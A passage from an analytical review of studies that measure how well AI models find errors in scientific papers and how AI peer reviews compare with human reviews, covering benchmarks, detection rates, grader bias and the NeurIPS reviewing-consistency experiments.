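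In Zhang and Abernethy's test, o3 found 48.2% of the errors, more than twice its rate on SPOT. The main reason is probably that the two tests had a different mix of errors. About four-fifths of the papers in Zhang and Abernethy's test were in mathematics or physics, where authors usually withdraw a paper over a faulty argument rather than a duplicated image.

The file format also affected the results. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet received papers as PDF files, it reported no problems in 65% of them and found 11% of the errors. When it received the source text used to produce the PDFs, it found 24%. A low detection rate can therefore mean that a model had trouble reading the file.

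### The Paper Assistant Tool on 29 of SPOT's errors

In June 2026, Jayaram and colleagues reported a much higher detection rate on part of SPOT for Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which checks a paper segment by segment and then merges the reports. Segments can overlap and include nonconsecutive pages, so one segment can contain both a theorem and its proof from an appendix.

The researchers tested the tool on SPOT's 26 mathematics and computer science papers with wrong equations or proofs, which contain 29 such errors. A single request to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of them (55.2%), and the full pipeline, using the same model, found 26 (89.7%). In one paper, the single request missed a false claim that certain maps between mathematical spaces never stretch anything, in a technical sense. The pipeline constructed a counterexample, which showed that the main theorem's proof had a fatal gap.

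Jayaram and colleagues list o3's 2025 score of 21.1% next to these results. The numbers are not directly comparable, partly because Jayaram and colleagues used a more lenient grader than the original one. The 21.1% also covers all 91 errors, including the duplicated images.

By a rough calculation, much of the apparent jump from 21.1% to 55.2% comes from leaving out errors that o3 could not see. Son and colleagues report results for 48 errors that a reader could detect without the figures, including all 37 wrong equations and proofs. On average, o3 found 34.6% of the 48, or about 17. Even if all 17 were wrong equations or proofs, o3 found at most about 45% of that type in a single run. If it did equally well on all 48, it found about 35%. The fair starting point for comparison is therefore probably between 35% and 45%, rather than 21.1%. The more lenient grader may account for some of the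 remaining difference.

The comparison between the single request and the pipeline is more reliable, because both used the same model, errors and grader, and one of the researchers checked every grade. But the sample was only 29 errors, so the true detection rate for errors like these could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 72% for the single request and 74% to 96% for the pipeline.

Jayaram and colleagues give no false-alarm figure for this test. Their surveys asked conference authors how accurate the feedback was but did not count false alarms. The pipeline may have found more errors partly because it made more criticisms. The researchers argue that arXiv would have caught more than half of the errors in these papers by sending each submission to a model once. This assumes that the papers' authors would have recognized and believed the correct criticism among the others, which they might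 not have done after dismissing several false alarms.

Web access is a risk here, as it is in tests with planted errors. Zhang and Abernethy gave their models no web access because a search could find the author's note explaining the error. The Paper Assistant Tool searches the web in its last stage, but nothing suggests that it found such notes.

### Mathematics papers that their authors corrected

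Authors often correct a flawed preprint instead of withdrawing it. arXiv keeps the earlier versions, so researchers can give a model the faulty version and check its review against the correction.

*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) used such papers to test a new way of checking proofs. A model first rewrites the proof as a set of short modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument. It then checks each module separately, assuming that the results it relies on are correct. A last step weighs the objections and lists the errors. In one competition proof, an early step showed that a set of numbers cannot contain both d and −d. A later step wrongly concluded from this that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign. The set {1, −2} is a counterexample. The rewriting put the earlier result next to the argument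 that misused it, and the model caught the mistake.

The researchers built their benchmark by searching arXiv for mathematics papers whose revision notes mention fixing a lemma, theorem or proposition. They checked the candidates by hand until they had 100 papers with 109 errors. Some are serious. One author wrote that a lemma's proof was wrong and that it was no longer known whether the paper's main result was true.

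OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini reviewed the papers with the modular method and with a single prompt, and the researchers combined the findings of eight runs for each. Both methods still missed roughly 40% of the errors and raised several flags per paper that matched no listed error. The modular method found more of the errors and raised fewer unmatched flags than the single prompt.

The number of unmatched flags is only an upper limit on the number of false alarms. An author's note may mention one error and leave out others, so some of these flags could be correct. The detection rate may also be too high, because the benchmark records where each error is but not what is wrong. A reviewer that objected to a flawed lemma for the wrong reason would still get credit.

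Barkallah and colleagues therefore made a second, smaller test from 16 proofs that AI systems had written for problems from mathematicians' own research. Two or three mathematicians had refereed each proof. They found 24 errors in 13 of the proofs and judged the other three essentially flawless. To get credit for finding an error, a reviewer had to give the correct reason it was wrong. In a single run with the larger GPT-5.5 model, the modular method found 66% of the errors with a precision of 77%. The single prompt found 54% with a precision of 76%. A flag that matches no known error is more likely to be a false alarm here, because the referees had read the whole proof looking for faults, although they could have missed some too.

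The newest and largest test of this kind is MathErrataBench, from *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-weight language models. It has 200 preprints, mostly in numerical analysis, the study of how to compute approximate solutions. Most of its 717 errors were identified from corrections in later versions of the papers. Only 47 are serious, meaning that fixing them would take an essentially new proof or a major weakening of the result, or that no fix is known. The table shows six of the 11 models tested.

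| Model | All 717 errors | 47 serious errors | Papers in which it found every listed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | 95.7% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 83.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8% | 80.9% | 24.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.9% | 78.7% | 16.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 89.4% | 17.0% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 21.6% | 53.2% | 6.0% |

Every model found a larger share of the serious errors than of errors overall. GPT-6 Astra missed only two of the 47 serious ones. This is encouraging for anyone who mainly wants to know whether a paper's results hold.

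The scoring ignored criticisms outside the answer key, however, and GPT-6 Astra made about 15 criticisms per paper, compared with two to seven for the other models. On average, it found 2.8 of the 3.6 errors per paper in the answer key, which leaves about 12 criticisms unscored. Some of these probably identify real errors that the authors never corrected, but if even half were false, each review would contain about six false alarms.

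GPT-6 Astra's severity ratings may not help much in sorting these criticisms. In 46% of the cases where it found a listed error, it got the severity wrong, misidentified the kind of statement at fault or named the wrong result. It found and correctly described every error in only 12% of the papers.

The models also did worse on text than on mathematics, finding on average 50% of the errors in formal results but only 35% of the passages that overstate the mathematics. In one paper, the text said an algorithm would approach the answer at an accelerating rate if the user reduced a setting, but the analysis proved only a steady rate for each fixed value. Dycke and Gurevych planted similar overclaims in machine-learning papers. These results suggest that current models still miss many such overclaims, even in fields where they check equations well.

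### How authors' admissions select the errors

Authors can admit only the errors that somebody has noticed. Unnoticed errors may be harder to find, so an AI reviewer probably detects a smaller share of all the errors in a set of papers than of the admitted ones. The detection rates from Son and colleagues and from Zhang and Abernethy also exclude errors that a reader could not detect from the paper itself, such as bugs in code.

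Selection can also make a test harder than ordinary reviewing. If an error is found only after publication, the journal's reviewers missed it, and they may have caught easier ones. The economist Alexis Akira Toda tested AI models on four such errors in economic theory papers, according to an abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026). Toda had helped identify or correct each error. Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT and the commercial tool Refine all failed to locate a true error without substantial human guidance. ChatGPT Pro did best and occasionally constructed counterexamples and corrected proofs.

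Four papers are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the result is a reason not to assume that GPT-6 Astra's 95.7% applies to every field. The models Toda tested were also older, and numerical analysis may suit language models better than economic theory. Toda concludes that a competent person working with a leading model can outperform current peer review, but that the model alone cannot yet refute economic theory.

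Contamination is a problem for all these tests. Once an author has posted a correction, a model may learn it in training. For example, a model trained on the corrected version of a preprint could recognize that the earlier version lacks a condition. Son and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing recent papers, but that helps less with models trained in 2026, after SPOT and the corrections were online.

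### Errors that nobody had reported

Researchers look for unreported errors, which a published correction cannot have revealed to an AI reviewer, by running the reviewer on ordinary papers and checking the problems it flags. *Nature* reported in August 2026 that AI agents were finding faults in decades-old papers and reference databases (*AI agents are checking the scientific literature*).

The checker in *To Err Is Human* calls GPT-5 twice, first to list objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or mismatched numbers, and then to remove doubtful ones. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and 83% of the flags that people checked were correct. It found one paper that described a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs as having 30 million.

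Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor. The researchers judged that about a third of them might change a result, affect how readers interpret it or confuse them. All the checked flags came from 60 papers in which the checker had reported at least one such mistake, so the 83% may not apply to other papers.

A search for false theorems covers less of each paper, but its findings are easier to confirm. The mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes such a search in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). For MathArena, a project that tests AI models on mathematics, he and four colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of arXiv papers and look for explicit counterexamples, then sorted the papers by the severity of what it found.

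| Result | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge: the theorem fails as written, but the intended meaning is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor: the error has a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

The theorem that every tree (a connected network without loops) has at least two end points is false as written, because a tree with a single point and no connections has none. This is an edge case, since the author clearly meant trees with two or more points.

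Confirming a counterexample means checking that it meets all the theorem's conditions and that the conclusion fails for it. This is usually much quicker than checking a proof, and it doesn't require finding the faulty step. Gehrunger writes that each counterexample was verified, but doesn't say whether people or a model verified them. If a model did, some of the counterexamples may be wrong, for instance because the model misread a condition.

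The search would also miss a broken proof of a true theorem, because true theorems have no counterexamples. It covered only the papers' main theorems, and some false theorems have counterexamples that are very hard to find. So if the verification was reliable, at least 5.9% of the earlier papers have a major error.

### Why the error rate may have fallen

The share of papers with a major error fell from 5.9% (39 of 656) to 1.5% (2 of 137). Because the later group had only two cases, its true rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 5%. The share of papers without any counterexample rose from 36% to 61%, which is much too large a change to be chance.

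Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably already checked their papers with AI and fixed what it found. Many colleagues had told him they now do this before posting a paper. He also suggests that more of the recent papers are partly AI-written, and that a model may have more trouble finding errors in an AI-generated argument. More than a quarter of arXiv papers in August and September acknowledged the use of AI.

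If authors fixed their errors, the papers improved, but if AI-written errors are harder for a model to detect, the papers could contain as many errors as before. Both explanations could be true at once. An author who checks a draft with a model removes the errors that the model can find, so a later search with a similar model will find little, even if many other errors remain.

The two periods may also differ in other ways. GPT-6.1 Sol could have learned about some errors in the older papers from corrections posted before its training ended, while there was little time for anyone to correct the papers from August and September. The mix of subjects and authors may have changed too, because arXiv received 30% more submissions in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier, according to *K2-Horizon*.

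Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations by removing a necessary condition from theorems in both groups of papers and running the search again. If the model finds the planted errors equally often in both groups, the newer papers probably contain fewer false theorems. If it finds a smaller share in the newer papers, at least part of the drop comes from the model missing more errors there.

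### Why a search cannot count the errors it misses

*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes a smaller search. Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers in research areas he or she knew well. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five mistakes were real. Some of the five papers stated theorems that have counterexamples. Another was Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, where the proof of a theorem misdescribed some of the objects it used, although the theorem still seems to hold. A co-author had noticed the same problem a few months earlier.

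Five correct flags out of five are encouraging but weak evidence of high precision. A reviewer with a true precision of 55% would get five right in a row about once in 20 times. More flags would give a better estimate, and collecting them takes fairly little work. Castillo-Ramirez points out that it takes a few minutes to verify that a lemma fails for n = 2, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

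That difference in effort is why searches can measure precision but not the detection rate. To find the errors the AI didn't flag, people would have to check everything else in the papers. Castillo-Ramirez acknowledges not knowing how many mistakes the AI missed in the papers where it found nothing.

To estimate how many errors a set of papers contains, researchers therefore need a detection rate from another source:

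errors per paper = flags per paper × precision ÷ detection rate

In *To Err Is Human*, the researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If its precision was 83% throughout, about 3.9 of its 4.7 flags per paper were real mistakes. If it also found 60% of the real mistakes, the average paper had about 6.5. But if it found only 30% of the mistakes that scientists actually make, the average would be about 13. The search doesn't show which estimate is closer, because the 60% was measured only on planted errors.

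Another way to estimate the total number of errors is to compare two searches, much as ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice. Suppose one reviewer finds 60 errors in a set of papers, another finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's errors. If it also found half of all the errors, the total is 100.

This works only if the reviewers miss errors independently, and language models do not. In MathErrataBench, 72 of the 717 errors were missed by all 11 models. If the models had missed errors independently, and every error had been equally hard to find, the expected number would have been less than one. When reviewers tend to miss the same errors, their lists overlap too much and the estimated total is too low. Comparing a model with a human reviewer would help if people and models tend to miss different errors.

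The surest method is for people to check everything, whether or not the AI flagged it. This is more practical for a set of problems with definite answers than for research papers. The research group Epoch AI had AI-assisted reviewers examine FrontierMath, its collection of 350 difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that this review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, Epoch AI revised 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. The 42% may include errors that weren't fatal, so subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give the number of errors the first review missed.

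## Scientists' and editors' ratings of AI and human reviews

Checking a review against a list of known errors leaves much of it unscored, including most of GPT-6 Astra's criticisms in MathErrataBench. Experts can assess the whole review by rating each criticism or by choosing the better of two reviews of the same paper.

### How scientists rated 2,960 criticisms

Kim and colleagues collected 82 papers published between 2020 and 2025, 73 of them in *Nature Communications* and the rest in *Nature* and five of its sister journals. The papers cover the physical sciences (38), biology (30) and health (14). For each one, the journal had released the human reviews and the authors had posted the pre-review manuscript, so AI reviewers could read the same version the human reviewers had read.

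The AI reviewers were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, which were among the leading models at the end of 2025. Each could open a paper's figures, supplementary files and code, run programs and search the web. The researchers blocked the publishers' websites so the models couldn't look up the published article or its reviews. Each model could make at most five criticisms of a paper and had to quote evidence for each one.

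The 45 scientists, about half of them faculty members, rated papers in their own subfields. They spent 469 hours in total, an average of a little over four hours per scientist per paper. They counted a criticism as correct if the problem existed in the paper and the reviewer had stated it clearly. They then scored each correct criticism for significance: 2 if addressing it would meaningfully improve the paper, 1 if it concerned matters such as typos and style, and 0 if the reviewer should have left it out. For criticisms that scored at least 1, they also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence.

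After rating the individual criticisms, each scientist named the paper's best and worst human reviewer. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that were correct, scored 2 for significance and had enough evidence.

| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Passed all three tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-rated human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
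| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong or unclear in 14% to 18% of their criticisms, about twice as often as the best-rated human. But when they were right, their criticisms tended to be more significant. GPT-5.2's advantage in significance and evidence more than made up for its lower correctness, and its lead over the best-rated human in the last column is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.009). The other two models' leads were small and could be due to chance. All three models did clearly better than the lowest-rated human.

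### Why the limit of five criticisms matters

These percentages leave out the number of useful points an author received. The best-rated human made about ten criticisms per paper, of which five passed all three tests. GPT-5.2 made about four, of which two or three passed. An author who wants to fix as much as possible would learn more from the human, but one with little time might prefer GPT-5.2's shorter list.

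Kim and colleagues describe the limit of five criticisms as a stricter bar for the AI reviewers. It limited how many useful points they could make, but it probably also raised the average significance of those points, because a reviewer allowed only five criticisms has reason to leave out typos. The human reviewers had no limit, and one of them made 72 separate points. A fairer comparison would use each human reviewer's five most important criticisms.

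The number of useful points may also explain why the scientists' overall verdicts were less favorable to AI than their ratings of single criticisms. When they compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the best human review 49% of the time, and the other two models' about 30% of the time. They judged the three models' reviews to be at least as good as the lowest-rated human's 60% to 73% of the time.

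The best-rated human is a demanding standard because the scientists picked that person after seeing how good the criticisms were. An editor who invites a reviewer doesn't know whether the report will be the best or the worst of the three. The AI reviewers' correctness, between 82% and 86%, falls between that of the best-rated and lowest-rated humans, so the AI reviewers may be wrong about as often as a typical reviewer for these journals.

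The scientists could also tell which reviews came from AI, since the AI reviews had a distinctive format and the survey asked about them by type. Their opinions of AI might therefore have raised or lowered their ratings of its criticisms.

### How far the raters agreed

Two scientists independently rated 908 of the criticisms and agreed on correctness for 85.8% of them. For the criticisms that reached the later steps, they agreed on the evidence 88.0% of the time and on the three-level significance score 59.9% of the time.

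Much of the agreement on correctness would be expected by chance, because the scientists judged most criticisms correct. Two raters who each approved 89% of the items at random would agree about 80% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is only 0.28 for correctness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is 0.82, because it is designed for lopsided ratings like these.

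At least one of the two scientists rejected 165 of the 908 criticisms as incorrect or unclear, but both rejected only about 36, so when one rejected a criticism, the other usually did not. A single expert's rejection of an AI reviewer's criticism is therefore weak evidence that the criticism is wrong, even when the expert works in the paper's subfield. The average rates in the table can still be informative, since random disagreements tend to cancel out over hundreds of criticisms.

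Kim and colleagues also tried AI models as raters. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the scientists' verdicts on correctness 87.9% of the time, slightly more often than the scientists matched each other. The researchers then built a benchmark on this result. In it, the AI rater passed 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms on all three tests, while the scientists had passed 60%. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the AI rater passed 53% and the scientists 50%. An AI rater can therefore agree with people about most individual criticisms and still exaggerate the difference between two reviewers, here from 10 percentage points to 36.

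### Recurring weaknesses and strengths

The scientists also commented on the AI reviews. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments about weaknesses into 16 groups, and the five largest groups contain nearly three-quarters of the 260.

The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that an AI reviewer lacked knowledge of what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not providing the settings and calibration data that an outsider would need to reproduce the analysis. The scientist who rated this agreed that the information was missing, but explained that physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, usually keep it within the collaboration.

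Whether this criticism is a mistake depends on what the review is for. The authors could not have acted on it, so it was useless to them. But an outsider can't reproduce the analysis from the paper, and a specialist who shares the field's habits is unlikely to object to them. Specialists will tend to rate the AI reviewer lower for such a criticism, even where the field's custom is questionable.

Another 46 comments were about demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope. An example would be asking for a large new dataset in a paper that proposes a new method.

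In 37 comments, scientists pointed out that a paper contained something the AI reviewer had called missing. Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of future air quality in China had not corrected for climate models' known tendency to underestimate fine-particle pollution in the region. But the paper described a calibration against measurements from 2012 to 2017 and gave the equation for it. Kim and colleagues attribute these errors to the AI models' limited memory. When an agent has read more files than it can hold, it replaces them with a summary, and details such as this calibration can be lost.

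The two remaining large groups of comments were about repetition among the three AI reviewers (28 comments) and reviews that were vague or wordy and didn't tell the authors what to change (24). Nine comments were about the AI reviewer citing evidence that appeared only after the authors posted their paper, a problem specific to testing on old manuscripts.

Of the scientists' 132 comments about the AI reviewers' strengths, the largest group, 45, praised their attention to statistics and method, such as noticing that a paper had treated related observations as independent. Another 28 praised them for reading the code. When GPT-5.2 reviewed a paper on using neural networks to describe electrons in solids, it compared the main equation with the algorithm and the program. The equation multiplied one term for each of the two directions of electron spin, but the algorithm multiplied two identical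 terms, so a reader couldn't tell which version had produced the results. No other reviewer, human or AI, had checked this. The scientist who rated the review admitted that they don't read code regularly because it takes too long.

An AI reviewer with access to the code may therefore find some of the mistakes that planted-error benchmarks leave out, but these comments don't show what share it finds.

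### AI reviews compared with paid expert reviews

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, chose human reviewers who worked under unusually good conditions. The manuscripts came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives university faculty feedback on a draft before they submit it to a journal. The service pays outside experts to read the whole anonymized manuscript and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. It tells them not to focus on whether the paper is good enough for a particular journal. From 2019 to 2026 it collected 134 reviews of 124 manuscripts, and 65 of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

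Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every manuscript under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it received the same instructions as the human reviewers and had no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it received a prompt written for the task and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, then judged the human reviews against the AI reviews. It compared each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. The tuned AI review won all 132 pairs with a consistent winner, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two pairs, GPT-5.5's preference changed with the order. EconoTimes also notes that a figure in the paper appears to show 134 wins out of 134, a discrepancy the paper doesn't explain.

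GPT-5.5 also compared the reviews in seven areas. *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Sina, gives the results. The AI reviews won every comparison on weaknesses, methods and sources, 99% of those on figures and tables, and 92% on each of theory, framing and communication. On a scale from 0 to 10, the AI reviews averaged 8.7 overall and the human reviews averaged 6.0.

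The largest gaps were in sources, where AI reviews averaged 9.55 and human reviews 4.73, and in figures and tables, where they averaged 7.57 and 2.95. Web search accounts for much of the lead in sources, since the matched reviews won only 62% of comparisons there. Many human reviews scored badly on figures and tables because they didn't mention them. Some of those reviewers may have looked at the figures and found nothing wrong. A scoring system that rewards comments in every area favors a reviewer who always comments, even though a reviewer who says nothing about a sound figure hasn't made an error.

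Three former editors of leading journals each compared ten pairs of reviews, one AI and one human. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 comparisons, and one editor never chose the human review. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reports that the editors did not know that one review in each pair came from an AI model.

### Whether the AI judge favored AI prose

Language models can give higher scores to text written by other language models, so GPT-5.5 might have scored Claude's reviews higher because of their style. King and Worthington tested this by having Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in an AI style while keeping their points. The rewritten reviews still won no comparisons, and their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87. If style had been the main reason for the AI reviews' success, the score should have risen.

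The AI review won all 44 pairs in which the two reviews were about equally long, so length does not explain the result either. When Claude and GPT models were alternated as reviewer and judge in 416 comparisons, the AI reviews won more than 90% of them whichever model was judging.

King and Worthington also considered whether Claude might have learned about older manuscripts from the articles that their authors later published. Without web access, Claude averaged 8.2 on manuscripts from 2022 or earlier and 8.1 on those from 2025 and 2026, so any such knowledge probably gave it only a small advantage.

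These checks are good evidence against the simplest forms of bias, but AI judges and AI reviewers may both value broad coverage and many references more than a human author does. Rewriting a human review doesn't change its points, so it can't reveal this preference, and neither can swapping the judges if the models share it. Kim and colleagues' AI rater exaggerated GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini, so a 100% win rate from an AI judge isn't a reliable measure of how much better the AI reviews were.

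Erz (2026) objects in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* that a language model generated the areas on which the judge compared the reviews, and that nobody checked them against areas chosen by people. This could distort the results for individual areas, but it cannot explain the overall ranking, which GPT-5.5 based on the two reviews without using the areas.

### How much the editors' judgments add

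The editors' votes are the best protection against an AI judge's preferences, but the 30 votes cover fewer than 30 pairs of reviews. According to Sina, the editors agreed with each other 80% of the time, so they judged at least some of the same pairs. If all three judged the same ten, the reported figures are only possible if a majority preferred the AI review in nine pairs and the human review in one. From that result, the AI reviews' true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 98%.

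The editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with each other, which Sina also finds striking. But GPT-5.5 chose the AI review virtually every time, so the 87% is just the share of the editors' votes that went to the AI review (26 of 30). A judge that always picked the AI review without reading anything would have scored the same.

The editors didn't read the manuscripts, and Erz reports strong indications that they weren't specialists in the papers' subjects. They could judge whether a review was clear, specific and constructive, but often not whether it was right. A later check addressed this objection only for the AI judge, GPT-5.5, by giving it the manuscripts. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs and never consistently preferred the human one.

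The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study, who knew the papers' subfields and spent hours on each paper, found a much smaller difference. Claude Opus 4.5 matched or beat the best human review in fewer than a third of their judgments. Some of the gap between the two studies must arise because King and Worthington didn't compare the AI reviews with the best of several human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 is also a newer model than Claude Opus 4.5. Having specialists judge the rapidPeer reviews with the manuscripts in front of them would show how much of the AI reviews' lead depends on the judges.

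### Incorrect claims and missed errors

King and Worthington also checked whether the reviews described the manuscripts accurately. They split the human reviews and the matched AI reviews into separate claims, hid each claim's source, and had a model compare the claim with the manuscript. A claim counted as incorrect only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, for example if a reviewer complained that there were no robustness checks but Section 5 reported some.

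| | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Claim assessments | 956 | 1,039 |
| Judged incorrect | 152 (15.9%) | 57 (5.5%) |
| Reviews with at least one incorrect claim | 64.2% | 37.1% |

The model that checked the claims seems to have done so reliably. People examined 90 of its verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, it had wrongly marked a claim by Claude as incorrect. The researchers also inserted 258 claims whose meaning they had reversed by changing a few words. The model caught all of them and did not reject any of an equal number of true claims.

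The researchers also checked the references in the tuned reviews, because language models sometimes invent sources. All 651 cited works with a standard identifier existed. In a sample of 100 citations that the researchers could assess, 99 were relevant to the point they supported.

Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best-rated human. King and Worthington's error rates seem to conflict with this, partly because their figure for humans covers all the reviewers, including the weak ones. The AI reviewers' criticisms in Kim and colleagues' study were also correct somewhat more often than those of the lowest-rated human, though the differences could be due to chance.

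The two studies also define an error differently. King and Worthington count a criticism as an error only if the manuscript contradicts it, so their 5.5% measures how often Claude misread the manuscript. It excludes, for example, a mistaken argument about statistics that a specialist could reject but nothing in the manuscript contradicts. The share of Claude's criticisms that an expert would call wrong may therefore be higher.

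Still, the result suggests that human reviewers also overlook things that are in the paper. King and Worthington's reviewers were instructed and paid to read the entire paper, yet nearly two-thirds of their reviews contained a claim that the manuscript contradicted. Kim and colleagues list such oversights as a weakness that humans do not share, and say that a person who read the full methods section would have seen the air-quality calibration.

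These ratings don't measure how many of the manuscripts' errors the reviews found. An AI review could win on "weaknesses" by listing more plausible problems while missing the one that invalidates the paper, and neither GPT-5.5 nor the editors had a list of the manuscripts' errors to check against. King and Worthington acknowledge that they did not measure whether the reviews led to better papers. Turner adds that their results concern peer review as advice to authors, not as help for editors deciding what to publish.

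The results may also be limited to certain fields. King and Worthington describe the manuscripts as ranging from statistical analyses to purely qualitative work, but Erz says nearly all were quantitative. King and Worthington say more evidence is needed on whether the findings hold outside rapidPeer and the social sciences. They also disclose that they helped create and run rapidPeer, although finding that AI outperforms the service's paid reviewers does little to promote it.

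### Two medical comparisons with opposite results

Two smaller comparisons from 2026 used ordinary reviews from medical journals. One, by Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok in the *Postgraduate Medical Journal*, studied 119 articles from *BMJ Open*. According to King and Worthington's summary, the human reports made more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT's. Rajakumar and colleagues conclude that AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgment and awareness of context.

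Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, came to a more favorable view of AI. They compared 77 human and 41 AI reviews of 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, which had accepted 20 and rejected 20. Two investigators rewrote all the reviews in one format to hide which were AI-written. Two editors then scored each review from 0 to 2 on seven qualities, such as precision, balance and politeness. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human reviews 11.4. The largest differences were in precision and balance, and only the difference in politeness could easily be due to chance.

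The AI and human reviewers' recommendations matched the journal's decisions about equally often. The AI reviews matched the decision on 27 of the 40 manuscripts (67.5%), and a majority of the human reviewers matched it on 23 of the 32 on which they weren't tied (71.9%). The human reviewers had an advantage because the editors could read their reports before deciding. The AI models worked in a "deep research" mode that searches the web, and all 40 papers, including the rejected ones, have since been published. A model might therefore have found the published version of a manuscript, though there is no evidence that one did. Because the rejected papers were later published, rejection is also a poor sign that a paper contained a serious error.

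The two comparisons may disagree because they used different models. Zancanaro and colleagues used Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini but don't give the versions or report each model's results separately, while King and Worthington identify the model in the *BMJ Open* comparison only as ChatGPT. Versions of ChatGPT released a year apart can differ greatly, and a deep research mode gives a model more time and information than a single request does. If Rajakumar and colleagues used an older or simpler version, that alone might explain why its reports were less detailed.

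The difference could also come from what each team measured. The cardiology editors scored how well each review was written and argued, so a review could earn full marks with a few precise, balanced points. The *BMJ Open* comparison measured how detailed and varied the points were. An AI review can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Similarly, GPT-5.2's short reviews had a higher share of good criticisms than the best human review, but fewer good criticisms in total. Scoring both sets of reviews by both methods would separate the effect of the measure from the effect of the model.

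## Agreement between AI and human reviewers

In the cardiology comparison, AI and human reviewers' recommendations matched the journal's decisions about equally often. Such a match means less if human decisions are inconsistent, and two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, found that these decisions vary a great deal.

### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 and 2021, the NeurIPS organizers sent about 10% of submissions to two committees that worked independently. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

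| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted the paper | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted it | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted it | 101 | 580 |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other did not accept | 49% | 51% |

A second committee would have rejected about half of the papers accepted in 2021. If both committees had accepted papers at random, at that year's rate of 23%, the second would have rejected 77% of the first's choices.

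Many of the disputed papers were borderline. After the 2021 conference, the organizers showed senior committee members the other committee's reviews of papers the two committees had disagreed on. In 48% of responses, the members said the paper could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right.

Sometimes one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. The organizers accepted a paper if either committee wanted it, unless the other had found a fatal flaw. They rejected only four of the 203 papers the committees disagreed on because of such a flaw. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether a flaw was fatal.

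Differences of opinion mattered more. Cortes and Lawrence split each reviewer's score into the paper's quality as all its reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general harshness, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. Once they removed harshness, personal opinion accounted for about half of the variation in scores.

### Why matching human verdicts is a weak test

The two committees of 2021 reached the same verdict on 679 of the 882 papers, or 77.0%. A program that rejected every paper would have matched a committee's verdict 77.3% of the time, because the committees rejected most papers. So a high rate of agreement with human decisions at a selective conference is not evidence that an AI reviewer can judge papers. The cardiology result is slightly more informative, because the journal had accepted half of the manuscripts, and giving every manuscript the same verdict would have matched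 only 50% of its decisions.

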